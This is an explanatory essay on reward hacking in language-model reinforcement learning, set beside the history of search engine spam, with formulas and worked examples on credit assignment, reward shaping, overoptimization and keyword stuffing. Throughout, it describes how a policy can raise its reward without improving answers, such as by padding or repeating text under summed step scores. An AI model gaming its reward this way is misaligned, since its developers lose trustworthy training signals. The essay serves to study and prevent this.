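# Token-level reward exploitation and lessons from the history of search engine spam

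## How search engines and language-model training score text

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After a model learns to predict text from a large body of writing, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a scoring procedure assigns them rewards, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. The reward may apply to a whole answer or to its separate steps, phrases and tokens. In both cases, it is a measurable proxy for the quality people want, and a model can learn to raise the reward without improving the answer. Researchers call this reward hacking.

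Search engines, like language-model training, score text by measurable features. In the 1990s, website owners learned to make pages and links that raised a ranking without serving the searcher. Search companies have been responding to this practice, known as search spam, ever since. Comparing it with token-level reward exploitation requires some idea of how each system turns a text into a number.

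### Ranking web pages

Google's *How search works*, a guide for website owners, describes three stages of search. Programs called crawlers follow links from known pages to new ones and download what they find. Indexing software then analyses each page, groups near-duplicates, picks one page to represent each group and stores the results in a large database called the index. When somebody types a query, the engine finds matching pages in the index and sorts them by estimated relevance and quality. Google says relevance depends on hundreds of factors, and it does not accept payment for a higher rank.

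Search engines sort pages using ranking signals, which are measured features of a page, such as how often it contains the words of the query or how many other pages link to it. According to the US Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), a set of notes that became an exhibit in the litigation over Google Search, Google uses more than 100 raw signals. Each top-level signal is a weighted sum of the logarithms of raw signals, and the system combines the top-level signals into one score, which decides the page's place in the list. Because of the logarithm, doubling a raw signal from 10 adds as much to a top-level signal as doubling it from 1,000. Google's engineers also design every signal to push the ranking in one direction only, so a site owner who can raise a favourable signal without changing anything else has no reason to stop raising it.

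The US Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025) lists three fundamental signals: anchors (links from other pages), body (the terms in the page) and clicks. Together they estimate how well the page fits the query. A separate quality score estimates how trustworthy the page is. This score mostly belongs to the site and stays the same from query to query. Engineers choose the curves and thresholds for most signals by hand, so that they know what to fix when a ranking goes wrong. Nayak explained that Google avoids simply predicting clicks because they are "easily manipulated" and a poor proxy for what improves the user's experience.

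### Training on rewards

In reward training, the model is called the policy because it serves as a rule for choosing the next token given the text so far. The policy generates one or more answers to a prompt, a scorer gives each answer a number, and a parameter update makes higher-scoring answers more probable and lower-scoring ones less probable. Developers repeat this over thousands of prompts.

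In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scorer is itself a trained network. People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. For tasks with a checkable result, such as arithmetic or code, a rule or test can supply the score instead, and the usual name for that is a verifiable reward. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard objective, which in slightly simplified notation is

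$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the policy, and π_ref is the model from which training started. The second term is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output distribution moves away from the starting model's. The smaller β is, the further the policy can move from the starting model to increase its reward.

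In this standard form the reward is sparse, meaning that the whole answer gets one score, given at its end. A dense reward gives scores along the way. Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 6, which is 102, and the policy makes a mistake in the second line of its answer.

| Part of the answer | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 6 = 60 | – | 1 |
| 7 × 6 = 44 | – | 0 |
| 60 + 44 = 104 | 0 (for the whole answer) | 1 |

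The sparse rule compares 104 with 102 and returns 0 for the whole solution, including the correct first line. The dense scorer checks the arithmetic on each line, so it finds the mistake, but it also gives a wrong answer two points out of three.

Researchers want denser rewards chiefly for the first of these effects. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, acknowledges that rewarding only the final answer was enough to get long chains of reasoning from models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1. But it identifies credit assignment, the problem of deciding how much each part of an output contributed to its reward, as the field's bottleneck, and says the problem gets harder as tasks grow longer. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) blames sparse rewards for slow learning and for policies that settle on mediocre behaviour. In *Token-Level Credit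 Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, Manvi, Hong and Frans (2026) report faster improvement when a second model estimates the value of every token.

However, their estimates predict how the whole answer will turn out, whereas the line-by-line checker in the table applies a new standard to each line. Both signals are dense, but they may be open to different exploits.

### Goodhart's law

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical "regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone who wants to use it for control. Lambert traces the better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to a 1996 chapter by Keith Hoskin.

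*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure that the law covers. Regressional failure occurs with any inexact measure, because selecting items with a high proxy score also selects items whose measurement error happens to be high. Extremal failure occurs when selection reaches cases unlike the ordinary ones in which the proxy tracked the goal. Causal failure occurs when somebody intervenes on the proxy, or on something connected with it, in a way that breaks its link with the goal. Adversarial failure occurs when another party with its own aims knows what the measure is and acts on that knowledge.

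These all differ from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. A policy that overoptimizes a reward gets better at earning it on new prompts as well as on training prompts. Lambert attributes the problem to the metric.

### PageRank and optimization by proxy

Two texts on the forum LessWrong connected search spam with AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, before researchers ran most of the experiments on language models. Alexandros Marinos published the first, "Is Google Paperclipping the Web? The Perils of Optimization by Proxy in Social Systems", on 10 May 2010. "Paperclipping" refers to a thought experiment about an AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips because making them is its only goal. Marinos listed an earlier LessWrong post, "The Importance of Goodhart's Law", as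 related reading.

The essay begins with newly hatched herring gulls, which peck at a parent's beak to get fed. The ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen found that the chicks pecked more at a long red stick with a striped tip than at a real beak. Their simple rule works in a gull colony because only beaks fit it there, but it fails when an experimenter makes another object that fits it.

Marinos uses the term "optimization by proxy" for cases where an algorithm replaces a quality that is hard to measure with a feature that is easy to measure and usually accompanies it. PageRank, Google's original link-based algorithm, estimated a page's quality from the links pointing to it. At first, people created those links while building the web for other reasons. Once site owners understood that Google counted links, they had a motive to manufacture them, for instance in link farms.

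Marinos also put the point in terms of Bayes' rule. Good quality causes links, and the search engine infers quality from links, so the result depends on the prior, which is the share of all pages that are good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of pages are good, and that half of the good pages and 5% of the bad ones have many links. A page with many links is then good with probability 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.04), or about 71%. If people chasing rankings add bad pages until only 2% of pages are good, the probability falls to 0.010 / (0.010 + 0.049), or about 17%, even though the algorithm hasn't changed. Link farms lower it further by raising the 5% figure, an effect that the essay's emphasis on the prior tends to obscure.

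A manipulator can also spend hours on a single page, while the search engine can use only a little computation on each. Marinos argued that adding more proxies does not fundamentally change the situation, because several proxies amount to one complicated proxy that is harder to manipulate but more profitable for the few who succeed. One suggestion in the discussion under the follow-up post, *Beyond optimization by proxy*, is to multiply measures instead of adding them, so that one enormous value cannot make up for two tiny ones.

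One commenter objected to the first essay that every search engine infers quality from evidence and none can observe it directly. That seems right, so using a proxy cannot be the fault in itself. Web search went wrong because people who gained from false results controlled part of the evidence.

### AltaVista and the highly rated sentence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI alignment, brought the comparison closer to language models in a comment on Ngo's *Why I'm excited about Debate* (15 January 2021), a post about having AI systems argue before a human judge. He imagined an AI that outputs English sentences, each of which a human operator rates from 1 to 100 for how useful it seems. This is a dense reward in the terms used above, because each sentence gets its own score. Yudkowsky argued that the scheme fails even if the AI never plans ahead and never tries to seize the rating button.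 His reason was that people can tell good arguments from bad ones only when the search for arguments that sway them stays below a certain intensity, and an AI whose sentences outscore any human's must be searching harder than humans do.

In the supporting example, a search engine for omelet recipes ranks pages by how often they contain the word "omelet", because recipe pages tend to contain it. At first this works, apart from a few pages that only quote the proverb about breaking eggs to make an omelet. Then sellers of Viagra notice that people search for omelets, and fill their sales pages with the word. Yudkowsky saw this as an abstract account of how AltaVista, an early search engine, failed.

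Call the true value of a page V, the proxy U and the error D, so that U = V + D. Let V and D be independent and normally distributed with mean 0. The expected true value of a page with score u is then

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U=u] \;=\; u\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(D)}$$

When V and the error D both have a variance of 1, a page at U = 3 has an expected V of 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 and an expected error of 1.5. If the variance of D rises to 10, a page at U = 11 has an expected V of 11 × 1/11 = 1 and an expected error of 10, so nearly all of its score is noise. Picking the top-scoring page is still the right choice, because an expected V of 1 is better than the average of 0.

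A wider search increases the error even in this case. With both variances at 1, the best-scoring of 10 random pages has an expected score of about 2.2, of which 1.1 is error. The best of 1,000 has an expected score of about 4.6, of which 2.3 is error. True value rises just as fast, so the searcher can still expect a better page from the wider search, though one worth less than its score suggests.

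Selecting by a proxy does harm when the proxy is less reliable for some options than for others. Arbital's encyclopedia article *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example. Five options are each worth $10, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. Five others are each worth −$20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Someone who chooses only among the first five always gets $10. If they choose the highest estimate among all ten, it belongs to a bad option about nine times in ten, and the expected result drops to roughly −$17. The estimates for the first five are as good as before, but the search now includes options with much noisier estimates.

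When AltaVista's programmers looked at the web, hardly any pages said "omelet" hundreds of times, so among existing pages, those that used the word more often were more likely to contain omelet recipes. A spammer can search all the pages that somebody could write, a far larger set that includes pages repeating the word without giving a recipe. A policy in training similarly searches the texts it could write, because it composes the texts that the reward model scores.

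The harm from optimizing a proxy depends on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors produce only a weak form of Goodhart's law, but that under a power law, where huge errors are rare but not negligible, the proxy can become negatively correlated with the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) works out one such heavy-tailed case, in which a very high score is much more likely to reflect a large error than high quality. A proxy can also be wrong everywhere and do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant, which still ranks every output correctly.

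For language models there is a direct measurement. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of human judgment and trained smaller reward models on its verdicts. They then optimized against the smaller models, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. They took n as far as 60,000. For best-of-n the true score followed the curve

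$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are fitted constants (this β is not the penalty weight above). The curve climbs until d = α/2β and then falls. The Gaussian formula cannot produce that fall, because under it the true score always rises with the proxy. Gao and colleagues put the decline down mainly to extremal failure: the optimized answers had moved away from the kind on which the reward model had learned. A KL penalty acted like stopping the training early. It limited how far the search went and did nothing to repair the proxy, though they warned that this result might depend on their settings. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), later work found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model.

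### The question about smaller pieces

Gao and colleagues scored whole answers, and Yudkowsky's imagined operator scores sentences, but the arithmetic is the same for both and depends on how intensive the search is and how good the judge is. A reply to Yudkowsky argued that judging single proof steps independently would avoid the problem.

The total reward of an answer in n pieces is U = u₁ + … + uₙ, where each uᵢ is the piece's true merit vᵢ plus an error dᵢ. A policy can now exploit n errors instead of one, and a phrase with a large positive error may be easy to find and reuse. The merits of the pieces also may not add up to the merit of the whole, as the multiplication example showed. However, a small piece may be easier to judge, which would shrink every dᵢ. The question is whether, for the same policy and amount of training, scoring smaller pieces creates ways to gain reward without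 improving quality that a single score at the end does not.

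## How a reward is assigned to individual tokens

The score for one part of an answer can be either a share of the whole answer's score or a separate assessment of that part. In both cases, the training algorithm receives a list of numbers. The sum of those numbers determines how much a policy can gain by changing a part or adding another.

Researchers treat writing an answer as a series of decisions. At step t the state s_t consists of the prompt and the tokens written so far. The policy chooses the next token y_t, and the new state is the old text with that token appended. The return from step t adds up the rewards from that token to the end of the answer:

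$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all frameworks for training language models set it to 1. With γ = 1, a single reward at the end gives every token the same return. With γ = 0.99, the first token of a 500-token answer would receive about 0.7% of the final score, and training would favor shorter answers.

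Training then moves the policy's parameters θ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

where A_t, the advantage, measures how much better things went after token t than training expected at that point. A positive advantage makes the token more likely in that context and a negative one makes it less likely. Methods of credit assignment supply either A_t itself or the rewards from which training computes it.

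### Spreading one result over every token

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which became popular for training on verifiable rewards, has the simplest rule. The policy writes several answers to one prompt, and each answer i gets a score R_i. Every token in that answer then receives the same advantage:

$$A_{i,t} = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

If two of eight answers are correct and score 1 while the others score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each token of a correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73, and each token of a wrong one gets about −0.58. A pointless sentence in a correct answer receives the same reinforcement as the step that solved the problem. Over many answers, the pointless sentence should appear at about the same rate in wrong answers as in correct ones, so its average advantage should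 approach zero, but this takes many samples.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm in RLHF, trains a second network to do some of this sorting. The network is a value function V(s), which predicts the return from an unfinished text. PPO usually computes advantages by generalized advantage estimation:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

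The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the advantages rely on the network's predictions. For example, an answer might have three sentences, each treated as a single step. If the network predicts 0.3 before the first sentence, 0.4 before the second and 0.7 before the third, and the answer finally scores 0.9, then with γ = 1 the three δ values are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. At λ = 0, the advantages equal the δ values, so each sentence gets credit for the change it made to the prediction. At λ = 1, each advantage is the final score minus the prediction before that sentence, which gives 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2.

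The value function never adds anything to the reward. At λ = 1, its errors cannot favour one next token over another on average, because the prediction subtracted from the return depends only on the earlier text. At lower λ they can, so if the network overestimates the return from texts containing a certain phrase, that phrase gets too high an advantage. The network keeps training on actual returns, which tends to correct the error, whereas developers usually freeze a reward model before training the policy on it.

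RLHF also subtracts a KL penalty at each token, so every token receives some reward or penalty even when the reward model scores only the complete answer. The KL penalty does not measure the quality of the answer.

### Dividing the final score

A reward model trained to score complete answers can also score incomplete ones. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, use this to give each token the change it made to the score:

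$$\tilde r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{\le t-1})$$

In the paper's example, a model is asked whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse, and its answer begins with "Yes" and scores 0.8. Ordinary RLHF assigns the whole 0.8 to the end-of-text token. The paper's method gives "Yes" the largest share because that word largely determines the reward model's score.

Now suppose a reward model gives an answer 0.2 after its first sentence, 0.5 after the second and 0.9 after the third, having given the bare prompt 0. The credits are

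$$0.2 - 0 = 0.2, \qquad 0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3, \qquad 0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$$

and they sum to 0.9, the score of the finished answer. Each intermediate score enters once with a plus and once with a minus. If the prompt alone had scored 0.1, the first credit would be 0.1 and the sum 0.8. This makes no difference to the choice between answers, because all answers to the same prompt lose the same 0.1.

Training on these credits still takes later sentences into account. The return is 0.9 from the first sentence onward, 0.7 from the second and 0.4 from the third. A first sentence that easily raises the score but leads to a bad answer will therefore lose that gain when the score later falls and the credits turn negative.

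Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, take the same differences sentence by sentence because, they argue, a single token often means too little to score. They then multiply each difference by a learned weight. With equal weights, as they point out, the weighted sum reduces to the ordinary whole-answer score. Unequal weights give a different score. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 turn the example into 0.10 + 0.09 + 0.08 = 0.27, and the same weights in reverse order give 0.33. Qiu and colleagues train the weighted sum on human preferences between whole answers, so their credits do divide up a whole-answer score, though a different one from the 0.9.

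Other methods divide the score without scoring prefixes. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the reward model's attention weights, which determine how much each token contributes to the internal representation from which the model computes its score. If α_t is the weight on token t in the last layer, averaged over the layer's attention heads and scaled so that the weights sum to 1, the token's credit is

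$$\hat r_t = \alpha_t\, R(x,y)$$

Using the attention weights adds almost no computation, since the reward model already computes them. *SCAR* (2025) argues that attention is only a heuristic proxy for importance, and uses Shapley values from cooperative game theory instead. A segment's Shapley value is the average change in score when that segment is added, taken over every order in which the segments could be added. These values also sum to the full score minus the score of an empty answer.

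### Scoring the pieces separately

Human annotators can judge parts of an answer directly. In Fine-Grained RLHF (2023), Wu and colleagues had people mark faults in spans of long answers, and trained separate reward models for different kinds of fault, such as irrelevance, factual error and missing information. If model k scores segment j, which ends at token T_j^k, the reward at token t is

$$r_t = \sum_k \sum_j \mathbf{1}[t = T_j^k]\; w_k\, R_k(x,y,j)$$

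before the KL penalty, where w_k is the weight that developers give to that kind of fault. Li and colleagues call the necessary labelling labour-intensive. It also brings in information that no whole-answer score contains, since a single number cannot show an annotator's opinion of the third sentence.

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a chain of reasoning. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, write the objective for K steps as

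$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k(x, y_{\le \tau_k})\Big]$$

where τ_k is the last token of step k. According to Yang and colleagues, Lightman and colleagues introduced the approach at scale with human labels for every step, and later groups cut the cost by generating labels automatically. In a common version, a model continues the solution many times from a given step, and the label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. A PRM trained on such labels predicts success, much as PPO's value function does. PPO uses the changes in its predictions, however, while the objective above adds the predictions themselves.

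The difference is easy to see in the three-sentence answer. The attention weights and the separate step scores in this table are invented.

| Rule | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score at the end | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Differences between prefix scores | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| Prefix scores added up | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
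| Separate step scores added up | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

Under the first three rules, a policy can raise its total reward only by raising the score of the finished answer, while under the last two it can also collect more intermediate scores. Yang and colleagues warn that each added shaping reward gives the policy something new to exploit. This warning applies much more to scores that are judged separately than to shares of the final score.

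Log-probabilities can serve as token rewards too. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Its derivation shows that the trained policy implies a reward for every answer:

$$R(x,y) = \beta \sum_t \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt. Each term of the sum is an implicit token reward. If training has raised a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.4 and β is 0.1, the token's reward is 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14. People labelled only whole answers, and the token rewards follow from how the model distributes its probability. Li and colleagues suggest that this built-in credit assignment may help explain why DPO works.

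PRIME (2025) applies the idea to verifiable rewards. It trains a language model on the verifier's right-or-wrong labels for whole answers and rewards the policy with both the verified result and that model's log-ratio for each token. The log-ratios add up exactly to the model's score for the whole answer, but that score is a learned estimate of correctness and can be wrong where the verifier is right.

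In on-policy distillation, which spread in 2025 and 2026, the judge is a stronger model called the teacher. The policy writes an answer and the teacher calculates how probable it would have found each token:

$$r_t = \log p_{\mathrm{teacher}}(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t)$$

If the policy gives a token probability 0.3, the token receives a reward of about 0.69 when the teacher gives it 0.6, and about -3.4 when the teacher gives it 0.01. The average total reward over an answer is minus the KL divergence from policy to teacher, so it cannot exceed zero, and it reaches zero when the policy matches the teacher. A policy cannot accumulate this reward by writing more, but it will learn the teacher's bad habits as well as its good ones.

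*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distilled Reward Shaping* (2026) takes token rewards from a branch of the policy that is given privileged information during training, rather than from a separate teacher. The method adds these rewards before computing advantages. Its stated aim is to preserve the direction that GRPO's whole-attempt score gives to each update.

### The shaping theorem

Researchers were adding intermediate rewards to help agents learn, and running into problems with them, long before language models. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm, in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated rider to balance on a bicycle and then drive it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the rider for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The rider learned to circle the starting point at a radius of 20 to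 50 metres, collecting the reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal.

The lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrates the problem with a row of positions. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. A designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so one step forward and one back give 1 in total. The agent can repeat this for ever. If the designer also subtracts 3 for every move away from the goal, the same two moves total −2, as they did before the bonus.

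Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a theorem. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which can be any guess at how promising the state is. Then add to the reward for each move

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where s is the present state and s′ the next. Whatever the guess, the best policy under the new rewards is the best policy under the old ones.

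For a task that ends, such as writing an answer, the proof is a cancellation. Let the answer pass through states s₀, s₁, …, s_N. The added rewards contribute to the return

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] \;=\; \gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

because each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus, when the policy enters the state, and once with a minus, at the same power of γ, when it leaves. Set the potential of every final state to zero. Only −Φ(s₀) is left, and it depends on the prompt, which the policy does not choose. Every policy's expected return from that prompt shifts by the same constant, so the policies keep their order and the best one stays best. A KL penalty does not disturb the argument, since it enters both objectives in the same way.

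Tasks that never end need another route, which Klassen sets out in full. Let Q*(s, a) be the best achievable return after taking action a in state s. It satisfies Bellman's equation,

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and on the right also add and subtract γΦ(s′):

$$Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[R + \gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a')-\Phi(s')\big)\big]$$

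This is Bellman's equation for the task with the added rewards, and its solution is Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, so the action with the highest value does not change.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists "loop immunity" among the benefits, meaning that a path that returns to its starting state gains nothing from the shaping. Text has no such loops, because a policy that repeats a sentence reaches a longer text, which is a new state and may have a higher potential. The cancellation over the whole answer is what protects a language model, since it ensures that a repeated sentence increases the total reward only if it improves the final score.

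### Conditions on the guarantee

The requirement that final states have zero potential is easy to overlook. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. When either is reached from a state with zero potential, the shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so for any γ above 10/99 the learned policy leads to the first state, even though its original reward is 0. With a single goal the mistake would do little harm, because every successful path would gain the same amount, but in language modelling every finished answer is a different final state.

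*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states this condition and a second one, that shaping must use the same discount factor as the return. Sources disagree on whether the potential may change during training. *Length Value Model* (2026), which proposes using predictions of an answer's remaining length as a potential, recommends freezing the predictor, because the standard guarantee does not directly apply if the predictor learns alongside the policy. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that allows the potential to change. Most of the disagreement can be resolved by looking at the cancellation, which requires the potential added on entering a state to equal the one subtracted on leaving it. A developer who scores each complete answer with one version of the potential meets that requirement, even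 if the next batch gets a newer version.

Li and colleagues correctly claim invariance for their prefix differences without discounting. The theorem gives the same credits if the reward stays at the end, the prefix scores serve as potentials and the final potential is zero. In the example, the last sentence gets 0.9 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.4. They also prove that shaping leaves exact advantages unchanged, because it lowers the value of a state and the value of every action in it by the same Φ(s). Any benefit must therefore come from helping a learner with limited data and an imperfect value function estimate those advantages more accurately.

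Chan and colleagues claim the same guarantee for attention-based credit, again with γ = 1. They use the potential

$$\Phi(s_t) = R(x,y)\sum_{i\le t}\alpha_i$$

The credits for a full answer add up to R(x, y) rather than zero, so the basic version, which adds them to the original reward, gives a total of twice the final score. Doubling every score doesn't change how answers rank, but with a KL penalty it has the same effect as halving the penalty coefficient β. The alternative version takes a weighted average of the credits and the original reward, which keeps the total at R(x, y).

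A less obvious difficulty is that the potential of an unfinished text here depends on the score and attention weights of the finished answer, which the policy has yet to write. Suppose the last token can be A, giving a final score of 1 with 10% of the attention on that token, or B, giving 0.5 with 90% on it. A then earns 0.1 and B earns 0.45. PPO reinforces a token according to the rewards from that point on, so it would favour B, although A makes the better answer. The rest of A's score goes to earlier tokens and does not count towards the choice of the last one. Mixing this reward equally with the original reverses the preference, giving A 0.55 and B 0.475. Prefix differences avoid the problem because later tokens cannot alter the credits of earlier ones, but Shapley values and the learned sentence weights of Qiu and colleagues still have it.

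*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) adds a bonus for good reasoning and derives it from a potential, but its claim of invariance looks too strong. In its derivation, the shaping terms sum to the bonus for the final response, which is the leftover term that Grześ requires to be zero. For example, two correct answers with bonuses of 0.3 and 0.6 receive the same original reward, but the second receives a higher shaped reward. The designers may well want this, since a bonus that cancelled completely could not make better reasoning the goal of training.

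### Limits of the theorem

The guarantee concerns the best policy under the original reward, whatever that reward is. If a reward model scores a confident falsehood at 0.9 and a correct answer at 0.7, every valid shaping scheme still favors the falsehood. Even a perfect redistribution of the reward across tokens would not remove the decline that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured when they optimized hard against whole-answer scores.

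The theorem also does not determine what a policy learns first. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that shaping has the same effect as starting from different initial values in Q-learning, an algorithm that stores a value for every action in every state. The potential therefore acts as a first guess at those values, and a bad guess can make learning very slow. In the worst cases, the time needed to first find the goal grows exponentially with the size of the task. PPO and GRPO do not store these values, so the equivalence does not carry over exactly. But they also start from an initial policy and stop after a limited number of updates, so shaping may still affect what they learn.

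Li and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on a question-answering dataset with three reward schemes whose designers claim they share one best policy. The average reward was 1.455 for PPO with a single final score, −0.428 for attention-based credit and 3.475 for prefix differences. They suspect that attention weights misrepresent what raises the reward model's score. Yet when they added random noise to their own token credits, as large as the normal spread of those credits, and corrected the total at the last token, training still did better than with the final score alone. Perhaps random errors average out over many answers, while attention favours the same tokens each time. If so, a model can learn a bad habit early from a redistribution that is consistently wrong, and the guarantee about the best policy doesn't help if training ends before the habit has gone. Chan and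 colleagues report that denser credit may lead to better local optima, meaning policies that no small change improves, but the same mechanism could also lead to worse ones.

The theorem does not apply when developers add up PRM scores without subtracting the previous score from each one. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes this point about reward functions written by language models. Even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which course of action is best, and a bonus at every step can favour longer attempts or delay the ending. Suppose the policy adds a fourth sentence to the example and the prefix score stays at 0.9. The total reward would not change if it were based on differences between prefix scores, but adding up the prefix scores raises it from 1.6 to 2.5 for an answer that is no better. Two proposed remedies change what is summed. The Delta mechanism rewards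 differences between neighbouring step scores, and min-form credit values a solution by its weakest remaining step.

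## Repetition and padding when scores are added up

Search engines had trouble with summed scores long before language models did. In the 1990s they ranked pages largely by the words on them, and a standard formula for how well a page p matches a query q was

$$\mathrm{score}(q,p) = \sum_{t \in q} \mathrm{TF}(t,p)\cdot \mathrm{IDF}(t)$$

The term frequency TF(t, p) is the number of times the word t appears on the page p. The inverse document frequency IDF(t) is higher for rare words, so "omelet" counts for more than "the". IDF depends on the whole collection of pages, which no single site owner controls, but anyone can raise TF by repeating the word. With raw counts, the hundredth "omelet" adds as much to the page's score as the first.

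### Keyword stuffing

In May 1996, the *Boston Herald* reported that site operators were loading their pages with hundreds of extraneous terms so that search engines would list them among legitimate addresses. This is usually called keyword stuffing. *Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) lists four ways to do it: repeating a few chosen words, dumping in many unrelated ones, weaving spam words into copied text, and stitching together phrases from different sources. Repetition raises a page's score for a few queries, while dumping gives it some score for many.

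Stuffed pages read badly, so spammers hid the extra words from visitors. They set the text in the background colour or in tiny type, or placed it underneath an image. They also put unrelated words in the keywords meta tag, a field in the page's code that browsers do not display. Google announced in September 2009 that its web ranking did not use this tag. Hidden text has honest uses, such as describing images to blind visitors, so a search engine could not treat all of it as spam.

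### Diminishing returns in BM25

Some ranking formulas give less credit for each further mention of a word. The best known is BM25, which Stephen Robertson and colleagues at City University in London developed in the early 1990s. For a page of average length, it replaces the raw count f with

$$\frac{f\,(k+1)}{f+k}$$

where k is a constant, often set to about 1.2.

| Mentions of the word | Raw count | BM25 with k = 1.2 |
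|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.96 |
| 100 | 100 | 2.17 |

The value stays below k + 1, or 2.2, however often the word appears. A document about omelets tends to use the word several times, so a second mention is useful evidence. By the tenth, the topic is in little doubt and further mentions add almost nothing. Any resistance to keyword stuffing was a side effect, because Robertson and colleagues designed BM25 to estimate how likely a document is to be relevant. They tested it on collections such as news articles, whose writers were not competing for rank.

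That resistance depends on the query. If somebody searches for "omelet" alone, a page with 100 mentions still ranks above a page of the same length with 10, because the formula narrows the gap without changing the order. The order can change when scores for other words are added. Suppose the query is "omelet recipe", both words have the same IDF, and one page has 100 mentions of "omelet" and none of "recipe" while another has five of each. Raw counting scores them 100 and 10, but BM25 scores them 2.17 and 3.55, so the second page ranks first.

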